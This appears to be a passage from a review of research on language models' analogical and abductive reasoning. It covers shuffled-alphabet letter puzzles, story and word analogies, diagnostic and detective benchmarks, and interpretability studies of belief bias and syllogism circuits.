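A letter-string analogy is a question such as "If abc becomes abd, what does ijk become?" Most people answer ijl, taking the rule to be "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced these puzzles in the 1980s to study analogy with as little outside knowledge as possible. But language models have learned the alphabet extremely well, and their training data probably includes many similar puzzles. To make memory less useful, researchers keep the rule and change the alphabet by shuffling its letters or replacing them with symbols.

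| Alphabet | Part of its order | Example | Question | Usual answer | Literal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | a b c d … i j k l | abc → abd | ijk → ? | ijl | ijd |
| Shuffled | b f z t … p d i c | bfz → bft | pdi → ? | pdc | pdt |
| Symbols | % ! @ # … & + ? = | %!@ → %!# | &+? → ? | &+= | &+# |

The prompt gives the whole order of the alphabet, so the solver doesn't need to know anything else. A model that uses the ordinary alphabet instead will answer pdj in the second row. The literal answers come from a different rule, such as "replace the last letter with t". That rule also fits the example, but people rarely choose it.

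### The dispute over GPT-3 and GPT-4

*Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2023) compared GPT-3 with people on several kinds of analogy. One kind used letter strings, which were changed in six ways: adding the next letter, moving the last letter forward, moving the first letter back, deleting a repeated letter, correcting a wrong letter and sorting. GPT-3 beat the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of problem, and the researchers concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged without specific training.

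Hodel and West's *Response* (2023) then tried a shuffled alphabet and changes that skip a letter. GPT-3 did much worse than people on nearly all of these problems. Lewis and Mitchell's *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) altered the alphabet more systematically, reordering 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters or using symbols. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People did about equally well on every alphabet, whereas the models got worse, especially on symbols.

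People did worse when the problems had extra complications, such as reversed order or distracting letters in between. With three complications, people got 26% right and GPT-4 got 20%, so the finding that people cope well with strange alphabets applies mainly to easy problems.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that shuffled alphabets test counting as well as analogy. They argued that a solver must work out two letters' positions in the list to see how they are related, and that language models count badly. They let GPT-4 run code, which it used to turn letters into numbers. In the example above, bfz → bft becomes 6, 7, 8 → 6, 7, 9, and pdi becomes 21, 22, 23, so the answer is 21, 22, 24, or pdc.

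In the version of their reply published in 2025, Webb and colleagues report that GPT-4 got 21.7% of the problems right without code and did about as well as people when it could run code. When they told the code-running system not to use code, it scored 22.5%. Reasoning step by step in words helped GPT-4 a little, but it still scored well below people.

One group of errors supports the counting explanation particularly well. In ten problems, GPT-4 had to extend a sequence with a letter two places further on. It solved only one, which was also the only one where it used code to measure the gap.

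Lewis and Mitchell objected that solving these puzzles only requires understanding "next" and "previous", not knowing that b is the sixth letter. They had asked GPT-4 for the next letter in each altered alphabet, and it was always right. But when Webb and colleagues asked it how far apart two letters were, it was right only 10.8% of the time. An analogy requires both skills, because the solver has to recognise the relation in the example before applying it. GPT-4 may have been able to apply "next letter" but not reliably recognise it, which would fit both results.

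Lewis and Mitchell also tested GPT-4 and people on three-by-three grids of digits with one missing cell, normally in the bottom right corner. When they moved the gap elsewhere, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, although it could locate the gap. People's accuracy rose slightly, from 72% to 77%. Moving the gap doesn't obviously require more counting, so the drop probably came from GPT-4's dependence on the usual layout. It depended much less on the digits, since its accuracy was still 79% when symbols replaced them.

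### Children and symbols

*Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2024) tested 62 adults, 42 children aged seven to nine, and several language models on the same five short puzzles, written in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a list of symbols. Adults scored between 88% and 91% on all three alphabets, and children between 62% and 67%. GPT-4o scored 85% in the Latin alphabet but only 63% in Greek and 48% with symbols. Llama 3.1 405B fell from 79% in the Latin alphabet to 27% with symbols.

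The models had no trouble with rules about repeating a character, which work the same way in any alphabet, but they had difficulty with rules that depend on order, especially "previous" and "two places on". Between 5% and 21% of their answers were literal ones like ijd, which the adults and children never gave.

We can learn little about reasoning models from these results, because Stevenson and colleagues limited each answer to ten tokens. That was too few for the models to work through the list in writing, while people could take their time.

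### Reasoning models on the shuffled alphabet

In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five newer models 1,200 problems each from Webb and colleagues' test. The change or the sequence moves through the shuffled alphabet one place at a time in half of the problems and two places at a time in the other half.

| Solver | One place | Two places |
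|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |
| People, from Webb and colleagues | – | 51.5% |

GPT-5.4 therefore has no general difficulty with a shuffled alphabet, and four of the five models beat the human average on the harder half. The human participants were online volunteers paid $3 for up to ten minutes' work, so a more motivated group might have done better.

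Correcting a wrong letter was unusually hard for several models. In the two-place version, Kimi K3 got 48% of these problems right, GLM-5.3 got 7% and Qwen got 3%. Some of these errors may be reasonable answers that differ from the answer key. Lewis and Mitchell give a similar problem in the ordinary alphabet: if bfghi becomes efghi, what does hirkl become? The answer in the key is hijkl, which repairs the sequence. But "replace the first letter with e" also fits the example and gives eirkl.

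Webb and colleagues found that GPT-4 with code made ten errors on the two-place version of this task, and that all ten followed a valid alternative rule. Long and colleagues didn't separate out such errors. If all of Qwen's errors on the task followed a valid alternative rule, accepting them would raise its two-place score from 63% to 79%. GPT-5.4 scored at least 93% on every task, so its answers nearly always followed the intended rule.

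Long and colleagues also didn't test the models on the ordinary alphabet, so their results don't show how much of GLM-5.3's poor performance is due to the shuffling. It might have done badly with the ordinary alphabet too.

Another problem is that the altered test is no longer new. All 1,200 problems use one fixed alphabet, and Hodel and West put problems with that alphabet online in 2023, so GPT-5.4 could have seen them in training. However, its score on the one-place problems rose from 89% at low reasoning effort to 99% at high effort, which suggests that it was working out at least some of the answers. In 2024, Webb and colleagues addressed the same concern about GPT-4 by making a second alphabet, and GPT-4 did about as well on it. Repeating that check with GPT-5.4 would take little work.

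### Analogies that depend on meaning

Letter strings have no meaning, but most useful analogies depend on knowledge of the things compared. In *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024) wrote new puzzles that connect words to strings of characters. They tested 194 Brown University students, mostly undergraduates, and seven language models, none of them a large reasoning model.

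In one puzzle, "square" goes with CCC, "rectangle" with ccc and "circle" with CC, so "oval" should go with cc. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B did not do significantly worse than people on puzzles like this. But a solver can get the answer from the letters alone, so the researchers also wrote puzzles in which the words are essential:

- Pants: H#H
- Glove: X#X
- Torso: V
- Foot: Z
- Head: M
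- Shirt: V#V
- Hat: ?

A shirt covers the torso, and V#V is the torso's code with a # in the middle. A hat covers the head, so the answer is M#M. People and Claude 3 got about 70% of these right, while GPT-4 and Llama got about 35%. Someone who looked only at the codes would have to guess among four plausible answers and would get 25%.

In a second set of puzzles, the code depends on facts about what each word refers to. For example, a horse is four stars, an ant is six exclamation marks and a chicken is two exclamation marks. The number of characters is the number of legs, and stars mean the animal is a mammal, so a human is two stars. The solver has to pick the two relevant facts from everything it knows about these animals.

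Claude 3 did about as well as people in all four versions of this task. GPT-4 got about 70% right when the code depended on two categories, such as sex and generation in a family, compared with about 40% for people. When the code depended on a number, GPT-4 got 20% to 30% right, compared with 50% to 60% for people. GPT-4 also miscounted characters in simpler checks, which supports Webb and colleagues' argument that poor counting can be mistaken for poor analogical reasoning.

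Counting can't explain two other differences. Changing the order of the examples made all three leading models worse but hardly affected people. The models were also worse than people at ignoring irrelevant information. When the researchers removed the words from the first kind of puzzle, GPT-4 completed about 90% of the patterns. When they replaced the words with unrelated ones, such as "banana" and "fireplace", GPT-4 scored about 60 points lower than on the normal puzzles, while people scored only about 15 points lower.

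### Surface likeness and shared structure

Stories make it possible to separate two kinds of similarity. Surface likeness means having the same characters, objects or setting, while shared structure means that events cause one another in the same way. In one story from a classic set of 18, a mule suspects that some pears are rotten and wants them so that it can find out, but it can't reach them and is disappointed. People and models then choose the better analogy from two stories about Cindy and some records:

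- Cindy suspects that the records are bad and wants to buy them to check, but can't afford them and is disappointed.
- Cindy wants the records but can't afford them, gets over her disappointment, and decides that they're probably boring anyway.

The first story has the same structure as the one about the mule. In the second, the low opinion comes after the failure and seems to be a consolation for it. Both stories are about Cindy and her records, so a model can't identify the answer from the characters or objects.

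Lewis and Mitchell found that GPT-4 got 86% of these problems right, compared with 78% for people. But GPT-4 got all 18 right when the correct story came first and only 13 when it came second, whereas the order made no difference to people. The correct stories also tended to follow the original story sentence by sentence. When Lewis and Mitchell rewrote them to remove this resemblance, GPT-4 fell to 72% and people to 70%. With only 18 stories, GPT-4's larger drop could be due to chance.

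*When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) describes a larger test, *Analogical Reasoning over Narratives*, that varies whether surface and structural similarity point to the same story. Models did well when they did but struggled when the analogy wasn't apparent on the surface. According to *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), larger models were better at story analogies, but their advantage shrank as the stories got longer. These tests used models from 2024 or earlier. Current reasoning models could do much better, as GPT-5.4 did on letter strings, but its success there doesn't show that they would, because finding the relevant structure in a story is much less mechanical.

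### Why examinations make analogy look easy

The seven models in LogiEval averaged 87% on analogies, their best result on any kind of inference. Examination analogies often use pairs of familiar words, and a model can solve many of these by association. Asked to complete "dog is to doghouse as chicken is to", young children often say "egg", which is associated with "chicken" but has the wrong relation to it. But if the options were "chicken coop", "garage" and "library", association alone would be enough to find the right answer.

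In *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?* (2025), Johnson, ter Veen and colleagues tested eight models on word analogies written for children. All eight did at least as well as the children, but the results changed when the researchers controlled for answers that could be found by association. They concluded that the models relied heavily on association, though it didn't fully explain their scores.

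Models do better on familiar material even when the format stays the same. In the multiple-choice tests by Zheng and colleagues, models that answered directly did about twice as well on word analogies as on abstract symbols, though the symbol problems may also have been harder in other ways. Shuffled alphabets give a cleaner comparison because the rule stays the same.

### What a new alphabet leaves familiar

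Shuffling the alphabet makes it unlikely that a model has memorised the answer, but the model may still have learned the rule well in training. "Next", "previous" and "sort" are among the most common operations in computer code, so a high score shows that a model can apply a familiar relation to new material, but not that it can find a relation absent from its training data. That may be why training on analogies in Zhu and colleagues' artificial stories mostly made a small model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

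Some of Hofstadter's puzzles require more than this. *ARCANA* (2026) discusses one in which abc becomes abd and the solver must say what xyz becomes. No letter follows z, so the usual rule doesn't work. One could answer xyd, or return to the start of the alphabet and answer xya. A neater answer is wyz, which treats the end of the alphabet as a mirror image of the beginning and moves the first letter back instead of the last letter forward. The solver has to notice that the obvious rule has failed and see both strings differently, which none of the six kinds of change in Webb and colleagues' test requires. But a test made of such puzzles would be hard to mark, because xyd isn't a logical mistake and the preference for wyz is largely a matter of taste.

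## Tests of explanation: choosing, inventing and revising hypotheses

A doctor who sees a patient with a fever and a stiff neck must think of diseases that would cause both and then decide which is most likely. Salimi and colleagues sort tests of abduction by these two steps, a division they take from the philosopher Peter Lipton. In tests of hypothesis generation, the model has to come up with explanations itself, while in tests of hypothesis selection it judges explanations that the tester supplies.

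Choosing a hypothesis is much easier to test than inventing one. If a question lists ten diseases, a program can check whether the model picked the one the patient had. If the model names a disease in its own words, someone has to decide whether "viral meningitis" matches "meningitis", and whether a sensible but wrong diagnosis deserves any credit.

### Choosing a diagnosis, naming one and asking questions

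In April 2026, Salimi and colleagues tested eleven models on both choosing hypotheses from a list and inventing their own. GPT-5.4 did best on the medical cases, which came from the DDXPlus collection. Given a list of candidate diseases, it ranked the right one first 80% of the time and in its top three 98.7% of the time. Without a list, its top three included the right disease only 63% of the time.

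Guessing explains part of this gap, since a random ranking of ten candidates would put the right one in the top three 30% of the time. The judge model's strict marking of the free answers also explains part of it. But GPT-5.4 missed more than a third of the diseases even with three guesses at each, and strict marking probably doesn't account for all of those misses.

Doctors also have to find the evidence. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, November 2026) uses a version of DDXPlus in which the model questions the patient before choosing a disease. Gemma 4 E2B, one of the smallest of the eight models tested, scored highest, with 44% of 50 cases right, while Gemini 3.8 Flash got 22%. The small model is unlikely to be better at diagnosis, so the scores probably depend heavily on how each model handled the interview.

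### Several explanations can be right

The table shows more of GPT-5.4's results from April, with human averages where the researchers report them.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Choose the event that links two observations | 87.2% | 91.4% |
| e-CARE | Choose between two causal explanations | 88.0% | 92.0% |
| MuSR | Choose the murderer in a story | 60.8% | 92.1% |
| True Detective | Choose the culprit in a longer puzzle | 42.9% | 47% |
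| AbductionRules | Supply a missing fact | 99.6% | – |
| NeuLR | Supply a missing fact | 70.8% | – |
| ProofWriter | Supply a missing fact | 21.5% | – |

The last and third-last rows are the same kind of task, but their scores differ by 78 points. The main difference seems to be how many answers are acceptable. The missing fact in AbductionRules is short and tightly constrained, while several facts may work equally well in ProofWriter. For example, if a system is approved for verified employees, and employees are verified once they pass a background check, then either "Alice is verified" or "Alice has passed a background check" would explain why the system is approved for Alice. GPT-5.4 scored 61.6 on ProofWriter when partial matches received credit, so many of its failed answers partly matched an accepted one.

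Everyday events can also have more than one good explanation. In one ART question, a man's wife has a public holiday off, and the couple later spend a relaxing evening on the couch. The two explanations offered are that they cycled at the lake all day and that they had no time to do anything. Cycling is clearly the better one, but a model that has to invent an explanation could just as sensibly write that they spent the day cleaning out the garage.

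In AbductionBench, a judge model marked a written explanation right only if it was equivalent to the reference explanation. The models' average accuracy on ART fell from 84.5% when they chose an explanation to 38.2% when they wrote one, and on e-CARE it fell from 82.8% to 47.5%. Correcting for chance lowers the selection scores to 0.69 on ART and 0.66 on e-CARE, which removes about a third of the gap on ART and about half of it on e-CARE.

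Scoring models against a reference explanation could account for much of the rest. In April, a judge model compared GPT-5.4's explanations for ART with human-written ones and chose GPT-5.4's 71% of the time. A model can evidently write a better explanation than the reference and still score badly because the two don't match.

In AbductionBench, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 73.3% on a sample of 50 True Detective puzzles, compared with 42.9% for GPT-5.4 and a human average of 47%. The best human solvers exceed 80%. Salimi and colleagues used one fixed prompt per test, which told the models to answer directly. The puzzles come from a public website, so some of them may have been in the models' training data.

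### When written reasoning helps

AbductionBench covers 27 datasets, from medical cases to cloud computing failures. None of the eight models tested was among the strongest available in November 2026, and four were small enough to run locally. On the tasks that supply all the evidence at once, the researchers compared a prompt for a direct answer with one that also asked for written reasoning. A model given the first prompt could still reason without showing it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

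The table gives accuracy without and then with written reasoning on six generation tasks. All figures are percentages.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuLR (missing facts) | 59 → 65 | 69 → 66 | 54 → 71 | 30 → 64 | 28 → 62 |
| ProofWriter (missing facts) | 37 → 40 | 40 → 44 | 42 → 47 | 39 → 17 | 15 → 53 |
| MedCaseReasoning (diagnoses) | 62 → 66 | 54 → 61 | 49 → 54 | 25 → 25 | 15 → 19 |
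| Matter to Mechanism (materials science) | 77 → 65 | 59 → 61 | 69 → 53 | 47 → 41 | 41 → 45 |
| UNcommonsense (unlikely events) | 79 → 79 | 71 → 70 | 66 → 58 | 73 → 69 | 64 → 55 |
| UniADILR (hypotheses from stated rules) | 43 → 33 | 72 → 76 | 64 → 47 | 40 → 3 | 9 → 4 |

The researchers conclude that written reasoning helps when a model has to chain premises or findings together, but often hurts open-ended generation. The NeuLR results support the first claim well. The evidence for the second is weaker, because one of the main examples is Gemma 4 E4B's fall from 40% to 3% on UniADILR, which the researchers themselves class as constrained formal reasoning. A program marks UniADILR answers by exact match, so a fall to almost nothing looks more like answers in the wrong form than worse reasoning. With only 50 questions per dataset, differences of a few points also mean little.

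Their largest gain was on NeuLR, where Qwen 3.5 4B rose from 13% to 68%. The smaller Qwen models often failed to complete their written reasoning, and the researchers scored only the finished answers. If the models tended to finish the easier questions, this would exaggerate the gain.

### Longer traces and lower accuracy

Answers with longer written reasoning were less likely to be correct. On short questions, GPT-5.6 Luna was right 78.5% of the time when it wrote two steps and 53.1% when it wrote eight. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy fell from 74.2% at six steps to 47.9% at twelve.

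Longer answers may be worse because they tend to come from harder questions, where a model that hasn't found a convincing answer is likely to keep writing. The pattern also appeared within datasets and among questions of similar length, but those questions still differ in difficulty. Each model answered every question three times, so the researchers could compare its long and short attempts at the same question. If the long attempts were still worse, the difficulty of the question couldn't be the explanation.

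According to a judge model that rated the steps, models moved from evidence to hypothesis about equally often in correct and incorrect reasoning. But when they were right, they had used more of the evidence (72% of the observations, versus 61% when they were wrong) and compared the candidate hypotheses more thoroughly.

Sometimes a model's answer doesn't match its written reasoning. In one True Detective puzzle, somebody stabs a customer in a department store's fitting room. A salesman last saw the victim alive at 10:36. Justin went into the fitting room at 10:45 with a green sweater and left the department at 11:04 without buying it. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote that Justin was "a likely suspect", then named a customer who had left the fitting room before 10:25. The written steps have headings and read like a summary of private reasoning, so the model may have switched answers in steps that nobody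 outside OpenAI can see.

### Keeping the first hypothesis

The AbductionBench researchers tested hypothesis revision by adapting AthenaBench, a set of questions about which hacking group was behind an attack. The model received 15 to 25 pieces of evidence over four to six turns and named a group after each turn. It could see all the earlier evidence and its earlier answers.

In 78.5% of the 400 runs, the model named the same group every time. The first answer was right in 74 runs and the final answer in 79. Of the 326 runs that began with a wrong answer, only seven ended with the right one. Qwen 3.5 2B changed its answer in 48% of its runs but never reached the right group.

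The researchers describe this as anchoring on the first explanation. Ignorance could also explain it, because a model that knows little about a hacking group won't recognise it however much evidence it gets. Giving the models all the evidence in one turn would separate the two explanations. If they did no better, the order of the evidence wouldn't be the problem.

A more important limitation is that the researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning in all the multi-turn tasks, or set it to the minimum for Gemini 3.8 Flash, where it can't be switched off. The results therefore show how these models revise hypotheses when they answer almost immediately, but provide very little evidence about how large reasoning models do it. The researchers also ran each case only once, to limit the cost.

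When the models could choose what to ask, runs in which the first question or test was relevant to the right answer ended correctly 39.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for the others. The first question may not be the cause, because a model that already suspects the right disease will both ask better questions and give better answers.

### The simplest explanation

A model's explanation can cover all the evidence and still be a poor one. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, measured how often models find the simplest explanation. Their program builds a small world of invented categories, arranged as a tree, then hides some of its facts. The model receives the remaining facts and some observations, and must propose hypotheses that explain the observations.

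In one of their worlds, rompuses and sarpers are both kinds of dalpist. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper, Jerry is a dalpist, and all three are rainy. The hidden fact is that all dalpists are rainy. A model could instead propose that rompuses are rainy, sarpers are rainy and Jerry is rainy. These also explain every observation, but there are three hypotheses instead of one, and the last restates an observation the model was given.

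Sun and Saparov call an answer weakly correct if it explains all the observations and strongly correct if it matches the hidden facts exactly. They also give it a quality score:

q = (average uses per proposed hypothesis) / (average uses per hidden fact)

A "use" is one appearance of a hypothesis in the proof of an observation, and q is 0 if the hypotheses leave any observation unexplained. In the example, the hidden fact has three uses and each of the three weaker hypotheses has one, so q is 1/3.

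With one hidden fact and a tree of one level, all the models scored above 80%. With several hidden facts, accuracy for nearly all models fell from above 80% to below 50% as the tree grew from one level to two. The average number of hidden facts rose only from 3.0 to 3.5, which by itself should have lowered a score of 80% to about 77%. Accuracy probably fell further because, with two levels, the model must also decide how general each hypothesis should be. At four levels, with about 47 stated facts and 20 observations, every model still explained all the observations at least 20% of the time, but very few answers were strongly correct.

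GPT-5.4 and o3 did better than Llama 3 70B at every world size. In small worlds, their hypotheses nearly always explained the observations but matched the hidden facts noticeably less often.

The instructions may partly explain this. The instruction in the paper's example prompts is to "produce hypotheses to explain all observations", with no mention of simplicity. When Sun and Saparov checked their quality score against human judgement, they told the judges to prefer concise hypotheses. The score agreed with the judges' choices 79% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The models had no such guidance, except perhaps from worked examples. Eight examples of the same size as the question improved strong accuracy in the larger worlds, but eight very simple ones made no clear difference.

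Strong accuracy also requires more than simplicity. In another of the worlds, three gergits are moderate, all gergits are dalpists, and the hidden fact is that all gergits are moderate. "All dalpists are moderate" also explains the observations with one hypothesis and earns the same quality score, but it isn't strongly correct. Caution is a reasonable ground for preferring the narrower rule, but Occam's razor doesn't favor either one.

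### Noticing a change and finding its cause

*Elenchos*, named after Socrates' method of questioning, tests whether a model can identify changes to a formal system, which avoids disputes about wording. In *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026) start with a system such as the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which every computation consists of applying functions, and may secretly alter some of its rules. The model has to decide whether any rules have changed and, if so, which ones.

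Models often recognised that a system had changed but struggled to identify how. They did much worse when several changes interacted, and frequently found only some of them. Larger reasoning budgets improved results modestly, though Steiglechner and colleagues call that finding preliminary.

Some gap between the two tasks is inevitable, because whether something has changed is a yes-or-no question, while the cause is one of many possibilities. But the model picks the cause from a fixed set of possible changes, so a mismatch in wording can't explain its failures. The result is therefore better evidence of weak inference than low scores on free-text explanations are.

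*DeFAb* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) also uses problems that a program can mark. The problems use rules that hold by default but allow exceptions, such as "birds fly". A conventional logic solver got every problem right in under 50 microseconds, while the best language model got 65%. The model's score fell to 23.5% under a stricter measure based on the worst result across four wordings of the same logic. The wording doesn't change which explanation is correct, so much of the difficulty must lie in how the models read the problem.

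### Detective work against people

Few of these studies compare models with people working under the same conditions. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) comes closest, using eleven cases from a detective board game. Each case begins with an introduction and a few questions, such as how the victim died. The player visits about 15 locations in any order, reads what is there, and answers the questions again after each visit. A model marks the free-text answers from 0 to 3, and its marks agreed with those of human markers almost as often as the human markers agreed with each other. The case texts aren't available online, so the models being tested are unlikely to have seen them in training.

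Five computer science students played every case for an hourly wage, and the best player on each case earned double. The overall score averages the final mark and the mean mark over the whole case.

| Player | Mean over the case | Final | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 1.81 | 2.46 | 2.14 |
| GPT-5 | 1.79 | 2.41 | 2.10 |
| Best student | 1.29 | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.05 | 1.86 | 1.45 |
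| Average student | 1.02 | 1.83 | 1.43 |

GPT-5 and o3-pro beat the best student mainly by reaching good answers earlier. By the end of the case, the student had nearly caught up. Leelawat and Griffin estimate that GPT-5 would outperform 98% of people like these students, but the study had five students and 37 questions, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 86% to 100%.

GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 performed worse relative to the students as cases got longer. Neither did worse on questions that needed more abduction, but GPT-5 itself rated how much abduction each question needed and rated most of them high, which weakens this second finding.

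Revision looks much better here than in AthenaBench. GPT-5's answers improved as evidence came in, but Leelawat and Griffin started a new conversation at every step, so the model had no earlier answer to stick to, while the students could see theirs. GPT-5 also had its built-in reasoning. Either the new conversations or the built-in reasoning could explain the difference from AthenaBench.

People are still far ahead of models on another board game, Concept, in which a player guesses a word from another player's hints. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Do You Get the Hint?*, report that people succeed more than 90% of the time and that no model they tested exceeded 40%. As in AthenaBench, the models had trouble correcting their first guesses as more hints arrived. They also misread what the other player was trying to convey, and they did worse in Dutch, French and Spanish than in English, so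 the game tests more than the ability to explain evidence.

### Inference, evaluation or elicitation

GPT-5 did better than motivated students on the detective cases, where it had to think of explanations, choose among them and put them in its own words. This result makes it hard to believe that models are generally bad at explanation, even though the median score for abduction was 42.5% in the pooled studies of 2025 and GPT-5.4 got 27% on it in the generated stories.

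Some of the lowest scores result from how answers are graded. A model that supplies a missing fact almost perfectly when only one fact would work still has that ability when any of three would work, though its score may fall. A fairer test of free-text explanations would ask judges whether an answer explains the evidence as well as the reference does, even if the two explanations differ.

Elicitation, or how the tester gets the model to use its abilities, probably matters most for revising hypotheses. On the detective cases, telling GPT-5 to discuss the evidence first or to criticise its own answer made no clear difference. But Leelawat and Griffin attribute about half the progress during 2025 to the arrival of reasoning models. The AthenaBench runs left out reasoning, the feature that seems to help most.

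Models still show some weakness in inference. GPT-5.4 failed to name many diseases that it could recognise on a list, and models in *Elenchos* found one altered rule and missed another. In both cases the model seems to stop searching once it has something plausible. Testers could easily check this by asking for another diagnosis, or a second altered rule, after every answer, including correct ones so that the request doesn't hint at a mistake. If models then found what they had missed, they had stopped too early; otherwise, they probably couldn't have come up with the missing hypothesis.

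## What happens inside the model

A model can reach a correct answer in several ways. If it calls a syllogism valid, it may have derived the conclusion, recognised one of the 24 valid forms, or just noticed that the conclusion is true. Testers can choose questions on which these procedures give different answers, but any two procedures that give the same answer to every question in a test will get the same score. Researchers have to look inside the model to tell which of those it used.

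A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each layer also contains attention heads, which move information from one token to another. With an open model, researchers can do three things:

- Train a simple classifier, or probe, to read a property such as validity off the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it.
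- Change the activations and see whether the answer changes, which is called steering.
- Trace a circuit, the set of components that carries out a computation, by switching components off or copying their activity from one run into another.

### "Valid" and "true" as directions

In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) looked for the source of belief bias in ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models judged whether syllogisms were valid and, separately, whether statements such as "all evergreens are pines" were true.

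At each layer, the researchers took the average activations for arguments the model called valid and subtracted the average for those it called invalid:

v(validity) = μ(valid) − μ(invalid)

The result is a direction in the model's activation space. Adding it pushes the model towards answering "valid", and subtracting it towards "invalid". This flipped nearly every judgement when done in late layers, but almost none in early layers. The researchers computed a plausibility direction in the same way, from statements the model called true and false.

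The two directions were quite similar. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two models reported in most detail. The validity direction had a similarity of between −0.17 and 0.13 with the directions for two other distinctions, harmless versus harmful requests and broader versus narrower terms.

Steering a model towards "true" could also make it call an invalid argument valid, and steering it towards "valid" could make it call a false statement true. In nine of the ten models, there was at least one layer where this kind of steering flipped more than three-quarters of the judgements.

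Combinations of model and prompt with more similar directions also showed more belief bias. In a statistical model of 57 such combinations, a 0.1 increase in similarity was associated with about 5.6 percentage points more bias. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that models confuse the two concepts because most valid arguments in their training data also have true premises.

Another explanation is that both directions partly encode approval, since "valid" and "true" are both favourable verdicts. The comparison with "harmless" counts against this, but that task was about requests, not statements or arguments. Asking the model whether each argument is flawed would be a better check. If pushing the model towards "true" made it answer "flawed" more often, the shared direction would encode something like "yes".

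Similarity also can't explain why written reasoning reduces the bias. The table shows the results for two models, with bias in percentage points.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Belief bias |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, direct answer | 81.6% | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, written reasoning | 94.6% | 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, direct answer with steering | 82.2% | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, direct answer | 86.5% | 21.3 |
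| Qwen3-14B, written reasoning | 96.7% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, direct answer with steering | 96.7% | 4.3 |

Across the ten models, written reasoning greatly reduced the bias but did not significantly change how similar the two directions were. Perhaps a model that has just written out a proof bases its verdict on that proof, so the plausibility of the conclusion has less influence.

The steering in the table adds the difference between a model's average activations on the validity task and on the truth task. It hardly changed Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy but removed most of its bias, so the model's mistakes were spread more evenly. Qwen3-14B appears to have improved a lot, but its steered accuracy is identical to its accuracy with written reasoning, so the figure may be a copying error.

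### Steering against belief bias

Other researchers have reported larger gains from steering. In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They computed the average difference between activations that led to correct verdicts and those that led to wrong ones, then added a multiple of that difference to the model's activations. Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy rose from 58% to 74%, and its content effect fell from 44 points to 6.

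Adding a fixed multiple didn't help Llama 3.2 3B, because it made the model better at valid arguments and worse at invalid ones, or the reverse. So the researchers chose the sign separately for each argument. Their program found the training arguments with the most similar activations, checked whether most of them were valid, and pushed the model towards the majority verdict. Accuracy rose from 78% to 93%.

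This gain shows that Llama's activations distinguish valid from invalid arguments better than its answers do, but not that steering made the model reason better. The program had the correct labels for the training arguments, so it was in effect classifying each new argument and supplying the answer.

Steering also had mixed effects on other reasoning tasks. On ProntoQA, which tests deduction from several premises, it raised Llama 3.2 1B's score from 49.6% to 53.6% but lowered Gemma 2 9B's from 62.2% to 52.2%.

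*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), describes a way to steer a model's activations toward the abstract form of a sentence. When the model reads "All flowers need water", a small added network predicts what the activations would have been for "All X need Y", and the researchers blend this prediction into the model's own activations. They scored six open models by accuracy × (1 − belief bias). Steering raised the average score from 58 to 97, while written reasoning without steering reached 72.

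The added networks may have learned to classify arguments too. During training, the researchers pulled each prediction towards an abstract argument of the same validity and pushed it away from one of the opposite validity. Ordinary fine-tuning on labelled syllogisms scored about as well, at 96. The networks were trained only on English, and their average score was 86 in six other widely used languages but 68 in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. Holding out some of the 24 logical forms during training would better test whether the networks had learned to remove content or to recognise valid forms.

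### A circuit that suppresses the middle term

In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) traced how GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 345 million parameters, completes a syllogism. They gave it texts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The correct continuation is C, but the model could wrongly produce B because "All A are B" has already appeared.

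To find the components responsible, they changed the second B to another letter, which breaks the link between the premises. They then copied the activity of single components from the original run into the altered one and measured how far the model's preference moved back towards C. The circuit they found has four stages:

1. Early heads repeat the first premise, which favours B.
2. Other heads detect that B occurs in both premises.
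3. A head in layer 11 uses this information to lower the score of B.
4. Later heads carry the information about the terms to the end of the text, where C now has the higher score.

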